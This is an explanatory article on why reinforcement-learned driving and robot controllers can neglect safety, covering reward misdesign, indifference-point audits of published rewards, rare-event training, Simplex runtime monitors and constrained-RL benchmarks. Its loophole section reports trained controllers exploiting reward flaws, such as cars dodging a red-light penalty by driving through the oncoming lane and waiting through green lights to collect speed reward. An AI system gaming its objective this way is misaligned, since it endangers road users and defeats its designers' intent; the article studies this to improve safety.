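# Why high-performing learned controllers neglect safety, and how runtime monitors are meant to catch it

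## Learned controllers, their objectives and runtime monitors

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or on simulated trial and error, rather than from rules that engineers wrote by hand. Self-driving cars, drones and some surgical robots rely on learned software for at least part of their work. Training adjusts the program until it scores well on an objective, a quantity the engineers chose to measure, such as progress along a route or similarity to a human driver. A program can score well and still be dangerous if the objective omits a hazard or gives it little weight, or if the hazard was rare in training.

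For this reason, engineers often add a runtime monitor, a separate component that observes the system in operation. It checks a condition meant to indicate that a hazard is present or imminent, and raises an alarm when that condition holds. A simpler, more trusted fallback controller may then take over from the learned one and brake the vehicle to a stop.

### One control cycle of a driving system

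*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical automated driving system as a chain of modules, each of which feeds the next. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) record the scene, while wheel encoders and inertial sensors record the car's own motion. A localisation module combines these measurements with a map to work out where the car is. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead, the perception module detects them and estimates their position and speed, and the prediction module extends their path a few seconds into the future. The planning module then picks a trajectory for the car, such as one that slows before reaching the pedestrian's path. The control layer turns that trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

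The chain then repeats on new data. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, point out that a system's past outputs partly determine its next inputs, because each command changes where the vehicle is. An error in one cycle therefore affects later ones. If the car fails to slow, the pedestrian is closer in the next image and the car has less time to act.

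Engineers can use learning for one link in this chain, most often perception, or to replace the whole chain. In an end-to-end system, a single model takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration, and engineers train all of it at once. Nebot and Berrio Perez identify Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, as the company's first system of this type. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, caution that the label is broad. Many end-to-end systems still build an internal map or a list of objects, and they count as end-to-end because training shapes every part around the final driving behaviour. Guan and colleagues say developers moved to this approach because a perception module with its own objective can do well on a detection metric that has little to do with good planning.

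In a modular car, a monitor can read the object list and the planned path, but in an end-to-end car there may be little to read between the camera image and the steering command. Sharifi and colleagues add that firms that assemble such systems often buy the learned components from suppliers and cannot see their training data or internal workings.

### What training by imitation and training by reward optimise

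In imitation learning, engineers record people driving and train a network with the objective of producing nearly the same steering and acceleration from the same images. Nebot and Berrio Perez say that the trained network tends to drive like a good human driver, with natural lane positions and smooth merging, because the recordings contain those habits. But the recordings contain few emergencies, and people respond to emergencies inconsistently.

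Guan and colleagues describe a further weakness, in which small errors compound. A small deviation takes the car into a position that the human drivers rarely occupied, where the network has little to copy, and its errors grow until the car leaves the route or hits something. Developers have tried to fix this by adding artificial disturbances to the training data and extra terms to the objective. The plainest form of the imitation objective, though, has no term for collisions, so a steering error of a given size counts the same beside a cyclist as beside an empty verge.

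Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The controller acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each step. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, state the aim as a policy that maximises the expected total reward. A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Over an attempt of T steps the objective is

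J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where r is the reward at each step and E is the average over everything that chance might bring. In driving, Nebot and Berrio Perez list larger safety margins, smoothness and fewer human interventions among the outcomes that a reward can encode. Somebody has to do the encoding. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, count this among the obstacles to using learned components safely, since safety and performance requirements must both become reward signals before training can act on them. "Do not hit pedestrians" has to turn into a number, and that number then competes with the numbers for speed and comfort.

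Designers can instead keep safety out of the reward. They count violations as a separate cost and require the trained controller to keep its expected cost below a safety limit. Könighofer and colleagues note that this approach does not guarantee safety during learning. The most common kind of reinforcement learning, which builds no model of its environment, has to try many unsafe actions before it learns that they are unsafe.

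Developers often combine the two methods. They use imitation to train a competent baseline, then reinforcement learning to improve it in rare and dangerous situations, many of them synthetic. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that the second stage can make a controller safer than humans, because it optimises stated safety goals rather than resemblance to people. Their argument is about what the method could achieve, and they name reward design, simulator realism and computing power as limits on it.

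### Controller, monitor and fallback

A runtime monitor is a response to whatever training failed to fix. The standard arrangement has three parts, and engineers know it as the Simplex architecture. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, its original purpose was to let engineers try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical machines. The three parts are:

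- a high-performance controller, which does the job well but comes with no guarantee of safety (here, the learned controller);
- a safe controller, which often does no more than bring the machine to a halt (the fallback controller);
- a safety monitor, which decides which of the two controls the machine.

In normal operation, the learned controller runs the system while the monitor continuously checks the system's state. When the monitor detects an anomaly or a danger, it disconnects the learned controller and passes on the fallback controller's commands. It switches back once conditions allow. However, switching rapidly between two controllers can make a machine unstable even when each is stable alone. Nesti and colleagues mention hysteresis as one remedy, in which the condition for returning control to the learned controller is stricter than the condition for taking it away.

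Safety in this arrangement depends on the monitor and the fallback rather than the learned controller, so engineers try to keep both simple and protect them from the rest of the software. Nesti and colleagues run the learned controller and the safety functions in separate, isolated compartments of the computer, so that the brakes can still be controlled if the learned side crashes or suffers a cyberattack. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) call simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors because it helps make them reliable. Not all monitors are simple, though. The one Sharifi and colleagues propose is itself a neural network, which forecasts how close the vehicle will come to breaking a safety requirement.

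A safety filter, a close relative of Simplex, checks each proposed action before it reaches the motors or brakes. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides a filter into a fallback policy, a monitor that decides whether the proposed action preserves safety, and an intervention scheme that overrides the action if it does not. The monitor may output a margin instead of a yes or no, but *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most filters still intervene in an all-or-nothing way. Könighofer and colleagues describe a variant that removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses.

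All these designs depend on acting while the system is still in a recoverable state, meaning the fallback controller can keep it safe. Under that condition and some assumptions about the machine, engineers can sometimes prove that switching to the fallback prevents an accident.

### Monitors that warn and monitors that intervene

Some monitors only raise an alarm, while others change what the machine does. Automatic emergency braking does both, as *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) describes. As the car closes on an obstacle, the system first warns the driver of a possible collision. If the driver does not brake, or brakes too gently, the system applies partial braking at a certain distance, stronger partial braking at a shorter one, and finally full braking.

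A warning prevents an accident only if somebody acts on it. In the supervised driving systems now on sale, the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take control at once. An intervening monitor relies on a fallback controller instead of a person. The accident rate of a car with an intervening monitor therefore reflects both detection and how well the fallback brakes, while a score for a warning-only monitor measures only detection.

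### Hazards in the surroundings and hazards in the machine

An operational hazard is a danger that arises from the surroundings while the machine works as built, such as a pedestrian in the car's path. A snow-covered road is another example because, as Gautham and colleagues note, braking that would avoid a collision in ordinary conditions may come too late on snow. A system hazard is a danger that arises from a fault in the machine, such as a dead camera or a faulty data link that delivers measurements late.

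These are working labels, and other classifications cut across them. Ferreira and colleagues sort threats by their effect on the input to a perception network, and they put defective camera pixels and fog in the same class, since both degrade the image. The remedies differ, though, because a second camera helps when the first one breaks but records the same fog. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) starts from the response and also groups the two kinds of hazard together. It treats severe sensor degradation, mechanical failure and a conflict with the surroundings that the vehicle cannot resolve as grounds for abandoning the trip and moving to a safe final state.

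Two standards for road vehicles draw nearly the same distinction. Bensalem and colleagues describe ISO 26262 as one of the established standards that focus on hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, which would include a dead camera. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because of an inadequate specification or a component that does not perform well enough. It explicitly excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. Bensalem and colleagues regard this second category of hazards as the crucial gap for learned components, which can fail without any malfunction.

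The labels match the standards only loosely. A pedestrian is not an insufficiency of the car, but ISO 21448 becomes relevant when, for example, a working camera and a working network still fail to register the pedestrian. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by people. Delays are hard to classify too. A broken data link is a malfunction, but Nesti and colleagues point out that the usual hardware and software for neural networks produce highly variable delays in normal use, because their makers optimised for the average case rather than the worst. A measurement can therefore be late because of a fault or because the design was never fast enough, and both leave the car equally little time to brake.

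### The four outcomes of monitoring

There are four possible outcomes at any moment, because the monitor either raises an alarm or stays silent, and the controller either would or would not have had an accident without intervention.

| | The controller would have had an accident | The controller would have stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Missed hazard | Correct silence |

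Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, treat missed detections in classification tasks as reducing safety and wrong activations as reducing availability, meaning the system's ability to carry out its mission. A monitor's coverage, the share of would-be accidents it prevents, and its false-alarm rate need to be considered together, because a monitor that constantly sounds an alarm misses nothing but makes the car unusable. False alarms can also be dangerous. Gautham and colleagues list unexpected braking with no collision in prospect as an unsafe control action.

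Whether an alarm is correct depends on what the evaluator counts as a hazard. Many studies count errors of the learned component, which are easier to label than accidents. But Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck and keeps a safe distance from it anyway. If a monitor flags the mistake, the alarm is correct when hazards are defined as errors but false when they are defined as accidents. The table uses the accident standard, which is difficult to apply because once the fallback controller has braked, nobody can observe what the learned controller would have done next. The evaluator can run the same scene again with the monitor off in a simulator, but not on a road.

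The table also leaves out the timing of alarms. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, and starts braking half a second after the alarm. It needs 22.5 metres to stop: 7.5 metres during the delay and 15² ÷ (2 × 7.5) = 15 metres while braking. An alarm when the pedestrian is 25 metres ahead therefore prevents the collision, but with an alarm at 20 metres the car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. The lower speed may well save the pedestrian's life, and a measure of injuries should reflect that benefit, but a count of accidents prevented would treat the late alarm as a miss. On snow, with braking at 2 metres per second squared, the same car would need about 64 metres.

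Gautham and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of in-time detection, which has to come before the accident and leave time for mitigation. Könighofer and colleagues similarly warn that enforcement methods may act too late to guarantee a learning system's safety if they change its behaviour only when it is about to break a rule.

A runtime monitor can raise alarms earlier by forecasting further ahead. Sharifi and colleagues treat the system's minimum reaction time as the shortest useful forecast, and they expect accuracy to fall as the forecast lengthens, so a designer who wants earlier alarms can expect more of them to be wrong.

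## Why the best policy for an objective can be unsafe

In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the formula that sets the reward at each step. If it gives a dangerous drive a higher total reward than a safe one, better training makes the controller more dangerous. A controller may neglect a hazard because the objective omits it, because the objective gives it too little weight relative to speed or comfort, or because it rarely came up in training.

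If the objective omits or underweights safety, the policy that maximises it is itself unsafe, and more training data cannot correct the objective. If the problem is instead that dangerous events are rare in training, the best policy for the objective may be quite safe, but the training algorithm fails to find it. More data can help in this case.

### Hazards missing from the objective

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that leaving an outcome out of an objective means giving it no weight. Its example is passenger experience. A controller rewarded only for progress may accelerate and brake harshly, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward.

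An objective can also penalise a hazard without accounting for how serious it is. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many driving rewards apply one fixed penalty to every collision. A low-speed scrape then receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. These rewards also give no penalty for a near miss, so a car that passes within centimetres of a cyclist scores as well as one that leaves a wide gap.

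*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a driving controller whose reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians, which made the car unreliable around them, though not uniformly dangerous. The controller learned by self-play on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia, with copies of it driving all the moving cars. In 64 test scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped 39% of the time. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%.

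Some safe behaviours are left out of the reward because nobody knows how to measure them. Sisask and colleagues suggest a penalty for driving past a waiting pedestrian, which is easy to define. But they have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a stop line, so they cannot yet reward the car for doing so.

The content of a reward may also affect which parts of the scene a controller uses. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compared driving agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards. It reports that agents trained with one reward gave the navigation route twice the share of attention (the weight a network gives to each part of its input) that agents trained with another did. However, attention is only an indirect sign of what drives a decision.

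### Reward shaping and loopholes

Useful feedback in driving often comes late, for example when the car reaches its destination. To speed up learning, engineers use reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed. One reward function penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

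Some forms of shaping are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 publications closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee. Abouelazm and colleagues found two reward functions that penalised hard braking to improve comfort, a penalty that could conflict with stopping for a pedestrian.

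Reward shaping can also create loopholes. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained an older driving system called Roach, whose reward includes a term for driving at the correct speed. At a red light the correct speed is zero, so a stationary car collects this reward at every step. Some controllers learned to wait through green lights until the next red one. Most stopped doing this with further training, but the final controllers still slowed as they approached green lights.

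The reward function used by Sisask and colleagues had a more dangerous loophole. It penalised a car for crossing a line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre.

### Hazards with too little weight

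A simple model shows how the weight on crashes affects speed. It is an illustration, not a published reward function. A car chooses one constant speed v. An hour of travel costs w, so a kilometre costs w/v. The number of crashes per kilometre is k·v^n, where k and n describe how risk grows with speed, and each crash carries a penalty C. The car minimises the total cost per kilometre:

w/v + C·k·v^n

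Driving slowly wastes time and driving fast causes crashes. At the best speed the derivative is zero, so −w/v² + n·k·C·v^(n−1) = 0, which gives

v^(n+1) = w/(n·k·C)

With n = 4, halving C multiplies the chosen speed by 2^(1/5), an increase of about 15%, so a car that would have driven at 50 km/h drives at about 57. The risk per kilometre rises by a factor of 2^(4/5), or about 74%. The expected crash penalty per kilometre still falls by 13%, because the penalty for each crash is half as large. An engineer who watched only that term during training would see an improvement while crashes increased. Doubling the value of time w has the same effect on speed and risk as halving C, since only the ratio w/C matters.

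The exponent n comes from road-safety research. According to *Nilsson's Power Model connecting speed and road trauma* (2010), Nilsson proposed in 1981 that fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of mean traffic speed, crashes with death or serious injury with the third power, and all injury crashes with the second. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, estimates the exponent for road deaths at 4.6 on rural roads and 3.0 on urban ones, although the urban figure is very uncertain. The choice of exponent makes little difference to the argument, since halving C raises the risk by 59% when n is 2 and by 77% when n is 4.6.

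These figures describe human drivers. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues found in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* that the relationship is the same for individual drivers as for average traffic speed, which supports using it for a single car. But a learned controller may react faster or slower than a person, so its k and n could differ. A safety limit sets the tolerated level of violations directly, so the designer doesn't have to choose C.

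### Hazards too rare in training

Suppose a controller crashes in one of every 10,000 training episodes, where an episode is one simulated drive, and the algorithm updates the controller after each batch of 1,000 episodes. The probability that a batch contains no crash is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

If a controller crashes once in 10,000 episodes and trains on batches of 1,000, about nine updates in ten use no crash data. When a batch does contain a crash, that crash makes up a thousandth of the batch, ten times its true share, so the update gives crashes too much weight. These errors cancel over many batches, but individual updates are noisy. The problem gets worse as the controller becomes safer. At one crash per million episodes, 99.9% of batches contain none. Yet even the original rate matters on the road, where a fleet making 10,000 trips a day would have about one crash daily.

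Liu and Feng (2022) analyse this noise mathematically in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Training adjusts the network in the direction given by a gradient, which it estimates from samples. Liu and Feng compare an estimate from all the data with one that counts everything except safety-critical events as zero. If ordinary driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, both estimates are correct on average. But the variance of the all-data estimate is at least 1/ρ times larger, where ρ is the proportion of safety-critical events, so the factor is at least a million if one event in a million is critical.

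That bound assumes that an ordinary sample is as noisy as a critical one. Liu and Feng argue that this is most plausible early in training, when the network's weights are still close to random, so the factor may be smaller later.

An obvious remedy is to train only on dangerous events. Liu and Feng warn that these must include near misses as well as crashes, so that the controller can learn which actions prevent a crash. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) applied a related idea to learning from labelled examples, updating the network only on the examples with the largest errors in each batch. The resulting controller did better on rare events but somewhat worse in common driving.

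Some hazards never occur in training. Sisask and colleagues gave their cars the exact position of every object, so no car had to drive with a hidden pedestrian or a failed detector. They regard this as a more fundamental limitation than the gaps in their reward. Their own experiments show how much variation in training can matter. They randomly changed how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration commands, without giving the controller this information as input. Controllers trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with different vehicle physics, and made no meaningful progress there.

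### An audit of published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues looked for such faults in 19 publications from 2017 to 2020. They studied ten in detail, but only one fully described its reward function and training set-up, so they wrote to the researchers.

One test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. People would easily rank staying parked as better. The scores could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

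| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, imitation then reinforcement learning | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving from camera images | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
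| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Most of the seven failed because the reward for progress was far larger than the crash penalty. The original CARLA reward gave one point per metre and deducted 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. In the system that combined imitation with reinforcement learning, a car at 60 km/h earned 60 points every tenth of a second, so it made up the 100-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian in less than 0.2 seconds. The separate-planner reward failed instead because it heavily penalized a stationary car for not moving at the desired speed, and a crash ended those penalties. The racing reward had no crash penalty, but Knox and colleagues caution against judging a video game by the standards of real roads.

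Abouelazm and colleagues describe a related case in which an obstacle blocks the road. If the reward penalizes every step spent waiting, a long enough wait loses more reward than driving into the obstacle. The roundabout reward subtracted one point per second and ten points for a crash, so waiting ten seconds was penalized roughly as much as crashing.

### Indifference points

The intersection and crowd rewards passed the first test, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would tolerate. They imagined a gamble in which the car completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which the gamble and staying parked have the same expected score:

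G(parked) = p·G(complete) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

In the intersection task, the total reward G was 0.8 for a completed trip, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for parking. Driving and parking therefore had the same expected reward when the car completed a fraction p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835 of its trips, or about five trips per crash. A completed trip was about 20 metres long and a crashed trip covered half of that, so the reward favoured driving over parking as long as the car drove more than about 0.11 km per crash.

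For driving through a crowd, the threshold was 1.02 km per crash. The article's appendix lists a crash score of −515.71 for this task, but its formula gives about −2,342. The table above uses the latter value, which is the only one of the two that yields the published threshold.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a drunk 16–17-year-old drives between police-reported crashes, by taking the US figure for that age group and multiplying the crash risk by 37. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of this drunk teenager. Even the strictest, the crowd reward, would favour a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often.

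The comparison is rough, because the crowd task involved collisions at about 5 km/h on maps 40 metres wide. The result also depends on the score given to a parked car. Knox and colleagues penalized it for two minutes of waiting, but for the highway task, where stopping would be unsafe, they let the car decline the trip for a score of 0. If the crowd task had the same option, even a perfect trip would score worse than declining, and no crash rate would be low enough to justify driving. The low thresholds are more convincing for the other eight.

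A simpler calculation, which does not appear in Knox and colleagues' article, shows what sets the threshold. Suppose parking scores 0, each kilometre earns r and each crash costs C. A car that crashes once every D kilometres earns r·D − C between crashes. Driving and parking are therefore equally good when

D = C/r

Knox and colleagues' formula gives the same answer under these assumptions. For driving to be worthwhile under the objective only above 100,000 km per crash, an engineer must set the crash penalty at 100,000 times the reward for a kilometre. In the original CARLA reward, the threshold is only about two metres per crash, even with the two-point penalty for leaving the lane that Knox and colleagues assume a crash also incurs.

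Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the reward in money, and they cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for preventing one death. If a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar, to pick a figure for illustration, the objective favours driving over parking whenever the car travels more than 11.6 million km per death. Liu and Feng put the human rate at roughly one death per 100 million miles, or 160 million km, so the objective would favour driving even at up to about 14 times the human death rate. Counting injuries and damage would raise the required distance, but parking is a weak standard of comparison, and a reward that passes this test may still accept a car much worse than a human driver.

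### Why designers keep the crash penalty small

Knox and colleagues themselves give a practical argument for lenient penalties. A controller at the start of training crashes constantly. If the penalty for a crash is very large, the controller may correctly learn that it is not good enough to drive, stop moving, and never collect the experience it needs to improve. In the terms above, parking scores higher than driving for any controller whose current distance between crashes is below C/r.

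Knox and colleagues proposed, but did not test, using a reward early in training that differs from the true reward. The crash penalty starts small and rises as the controller improves, until it reaches the value that reflects real-world risk tolerance. Starting with a good policy, for example one trained by imitation, could also help.

Eight of the publications describe how the researchers designed their rewards, and in all eight they adjusted the terms or weights by hand until the controller learned to drive acceptably. A penalty chosen this way is one that a particular algorithm could learn with during a particular training run, and it may be far too low for the finished controller.

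Later designs also try to avoid producing cars that refuse to move. Jaeger and colleagues keep their crash penalty small so that a policy early in training does not lose points for setting off. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead sets a collision penalty large enough to dominate every other term, but it also penalises unnecessary stops. Rewarding safety directly can also encourage a car to stay still. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a bonus for each time step without a collision, which a parked car would earn too.

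### Reward designs since the audit

The audited rewards are now six to nine years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the full scoring on newer ones. In the closest successor, a 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the reward functions they reviewed still added up safety, progress and comfort without giving safety priority. They also found that Knox and colleagues' manual checks were the only published method for validating a driving reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise describes a weighted sum as the typical form. In a sum, enough progress can make up for any finite safety penalty.

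Later in 2024, *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* presented an automated check of the reward. It represents the reward as a small state machine and combines it with a model of the vehicle. A model checker, a program that searches such models exhaustively, then checks, for example, that other rewards cannot make up for a loss of safety reward. If a check fails, the program returns a counterexample that designers can use to correct the reward before training begins.

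Some recent reward values are still lenient by the indifference test. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If parking scores 0, these values favour driving unless more than five in seven trips end by hitting a vehicle, or more than five in eight by hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for reaching the goal and deducts 50 for a collision, so driving breaks even at two crashes per success. These calculations leave out the smaller rewards at each step and any safety mechanism outside the reward, so they do not describe the complete systems.

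Other designs address particular faults. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a penalty that grows as the car gets dangerously close to other vehicles or obstacles. It adapts Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances. A year earlier, Abouelazm and colleagues had found no reinforcement learning system that used them. A graded penalty distinguishes a near miss from a safe pass. It also helps with the rarity of crashes, since close approaches are much more common.

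Jaeger and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a reward of at most 100 points for completing the route. Minor violations such as speeding multiply the points earned at that moment by a factor below one, and a crash ends the drive and deducts one point. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also penalizes a crash by ending progress. It halts the offending car in place, where it becomes an obstacle for the others.

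### From the reward function to the trained controller

The CaRL reward is unsafe by Knox and colleagues' first test, which compares crashing with parking. A car that crashes halfway scores 49 and a parked car scores 0. Yet the best policy for this reward avoids crashing whenever it can, because a crash at the halfway point also forfeits the 50 points still available. A competent controller can usually choose between crashing and arriving safely. A small crash penalty becomes a problem when safety requires giving up reward, for example when the car must slow down for a pedestrian who might step out.

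In simulation, the trained CaRL controller hit far fewer pedestrians than Roach, with a benchmark rate of 0.01 compared with 0.45. It also trained on about 30 times as much data, so the reward does not account for the whole difference.

In a starker example from Sisask and colleagues, cars driving at 50 km/h earn about 3.6 points per kilometre for reaching waypoints and lose about 2.4 points for a crash at the highest penalty setting. By the C/r formula, the indifference point is roughly two-thirds of a kilometre per crash. Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system whose reward Sisask and colleagues largely followed, reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. The indifference point did not predict how often the trained cars crashed.

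The weight on crashes affected behaviour, though less smoothly than the speed model suggests. Sisask and colleagues gave each car a random crash weight between 0 and 1 during training. Cars with weights below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. Above 0.25, however, the weight had no visible effect on how often cars ran off the road.

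Training can also optimise something other than the total reward that an audit calculates. Most of the systems that Knox and colleagues examined discounted future rewards, commonly by 1% per step. At that rate, with ten steps a second, a reward 50 seconds away counts for less than 1% of its full value. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations because they regard it as part of the learning method, not the task. Their scores therefore reflect the objective the designers specified, which may differ from the one the algorithm optimised.

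Controllers trained with similar rewards can still drive differently. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow modelled and penalised red lights much as they did. But on one CARLA benchmark, their better-performing controller had a red-light violation rate of 2.20, against 0.01 for Gigaflow. They attribute most of their controller's violations to their simulator and CARLA using different criteria for when a car has entered the intersection, and the rest to the oncoming-lane loophole. They cannot explain why Gigaflow avoided both problems.

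## What controllers learn with and without a safety limit

Auditing a reward function can expose faults before training, but it can't predict how the finished controller will drive. To measure that directly, researchers train controllers on the same task with different objectives, some of which include a safety limit, and count each controller's violations.

### The constrained problem

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer keeps violations out of the reward and adds them up separately. Over an attempt of T steps, the expected cost of a policy π is

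J_c(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T]

where c is the cost at each step, for example 1 while the car is above the speed limit and 0 otherwise. The designer picks a safety limit d, and the training problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected total reward. The algorithm then has to work out how heavily to penalise violations.

### How training raises the price of violations

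A common method gives violations a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and changes it during training. The controller trains on

J(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d)

Since λ·d is the same for every policy, this amounts to subtracting λ·c from the reward at each step. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The current controller runs for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm measures its average cost.
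2. The algorithm adjusts the controller to score higher on reward minus λ times cost.
3. The algorithm adds η·(average cost − d) to λ, but never lets λ fall below zero. The constant η sets how fast the price moves.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, starts λ at zero, sets η to 3, and divides the limit by the number of steps in an episode. In one task, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is 25, or 0.025 per step. A controller trained on reward alone in that task has a cost of about 100, or 0.1 per step. At that cost, the rule above would raise λ by 3 × (0.1 − 0.025) = 0.225 per round. If the cost fell to 40, λ would rise by only 0.045 per round, and at 25 it would stop changing.

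If the cost drops below the limit, λ falls and the penalty for violations shrinks. Training therefore doesn't push the cost much below d, so the limit works as a target. In this task, the trained controller ended with a cost of 24.9.

The multiplier also reacts only to violations that have already happened, so the cost can exceed the limit for part of training. In a task where a humanoid robot runs under a speed limit, three of four constrained methods broke the limit during training, although all four met it at the end. Such violations are harmless in a simulator but could cause harm on a road. One variant of the multiplier also responds to how fast the cost is changing, and it overshot less than the plain multiplier on every task where either overshot.

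### The CRAX benchmark

CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In three tasks, a ball-shaped robot drives to goals, pushes a block to a goal or circles a point while avoiding hazards. In a fourth, a robot arm reaches for a target without crossing marked areas. In the other four, walking robots must stay under a speed limit, duck under a low ceiling, keep certain feet off the floor or step around hazard zones. Higher levels add obstacles or tighten the rule. In several tasks, the cost is one unit for each time step that the robot breaks the rule, and in others it grows with how badly the robot breaks it.

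Tomilin and colleagues trained each controller for 500 million steps and repeated every run with ten random seeds. They called a controller safe on a task if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. They trained PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on reward alone. They also tested seven methods that take the cost into account. One of these subtracts the cost from the reward, and another, PPO-Lagrangian, uses the multiplier described above.

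| Share of tasks within the limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| PPO, cost subtracted from reward | 88% | 38% | 25% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% |

Subtracting the cost from the reward applies the same penalty on every task, one unit of reward per unit of cost. This penalty was larger than necessary on the easiest speed-limit task, where the cost fell to 1.0 although the limit was 25. It was far too small on the easiest block-pushing task, where the cost was 151. PPO-Lagrangian adjusted the penalty for each task and ended with costs of 12 and 18.

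The percentages don't show how far a controller exceeded the limit. PPO-Lagrangian failed only once, with a cost of 25.3, while reward-only PPO reached a cost of 1,245 on one task. Even a controller counted as "safe" may break the rule on 25 steps of every episode.

### How much reward the limit costs

PPO-Lagrangian earned less reward in exchange for its safety record. The next table lists the average reward per episode at the hardest level, with the cost in brackets. The last column gives the highest reward that any of the eight methods earned within the limit.

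| Task, level 3 | PPO, reward only | PPO-Lagrangian | Best within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to goals | 25.7 (193) | 7.0 (19) | 56.0 (24) |
| Push a block | 49.5 (461) | 5.8 (25) | 40.8 (24) |
| Circle a point | 127.5 (99) | 53.5 (19) | 57.7 (24) |
| Reach with an arm | 206.2 (106) | 18.5 (23) | 125.4 (24) |
| Run under a speed limit | 2,583 (607) | 844 (15) | 903 (4) |
| Walk under a low ceiling | 3,868 (54) | 1,984 (6) | 2,753 (5) |
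| Walk around hazard zones | 11,025 (37) | 2,076 (15) | 4,303 (9) |
| Walk with feet lifted | 15.6 (136) | 0.0 (1.4) | 0.1 (1.4) |

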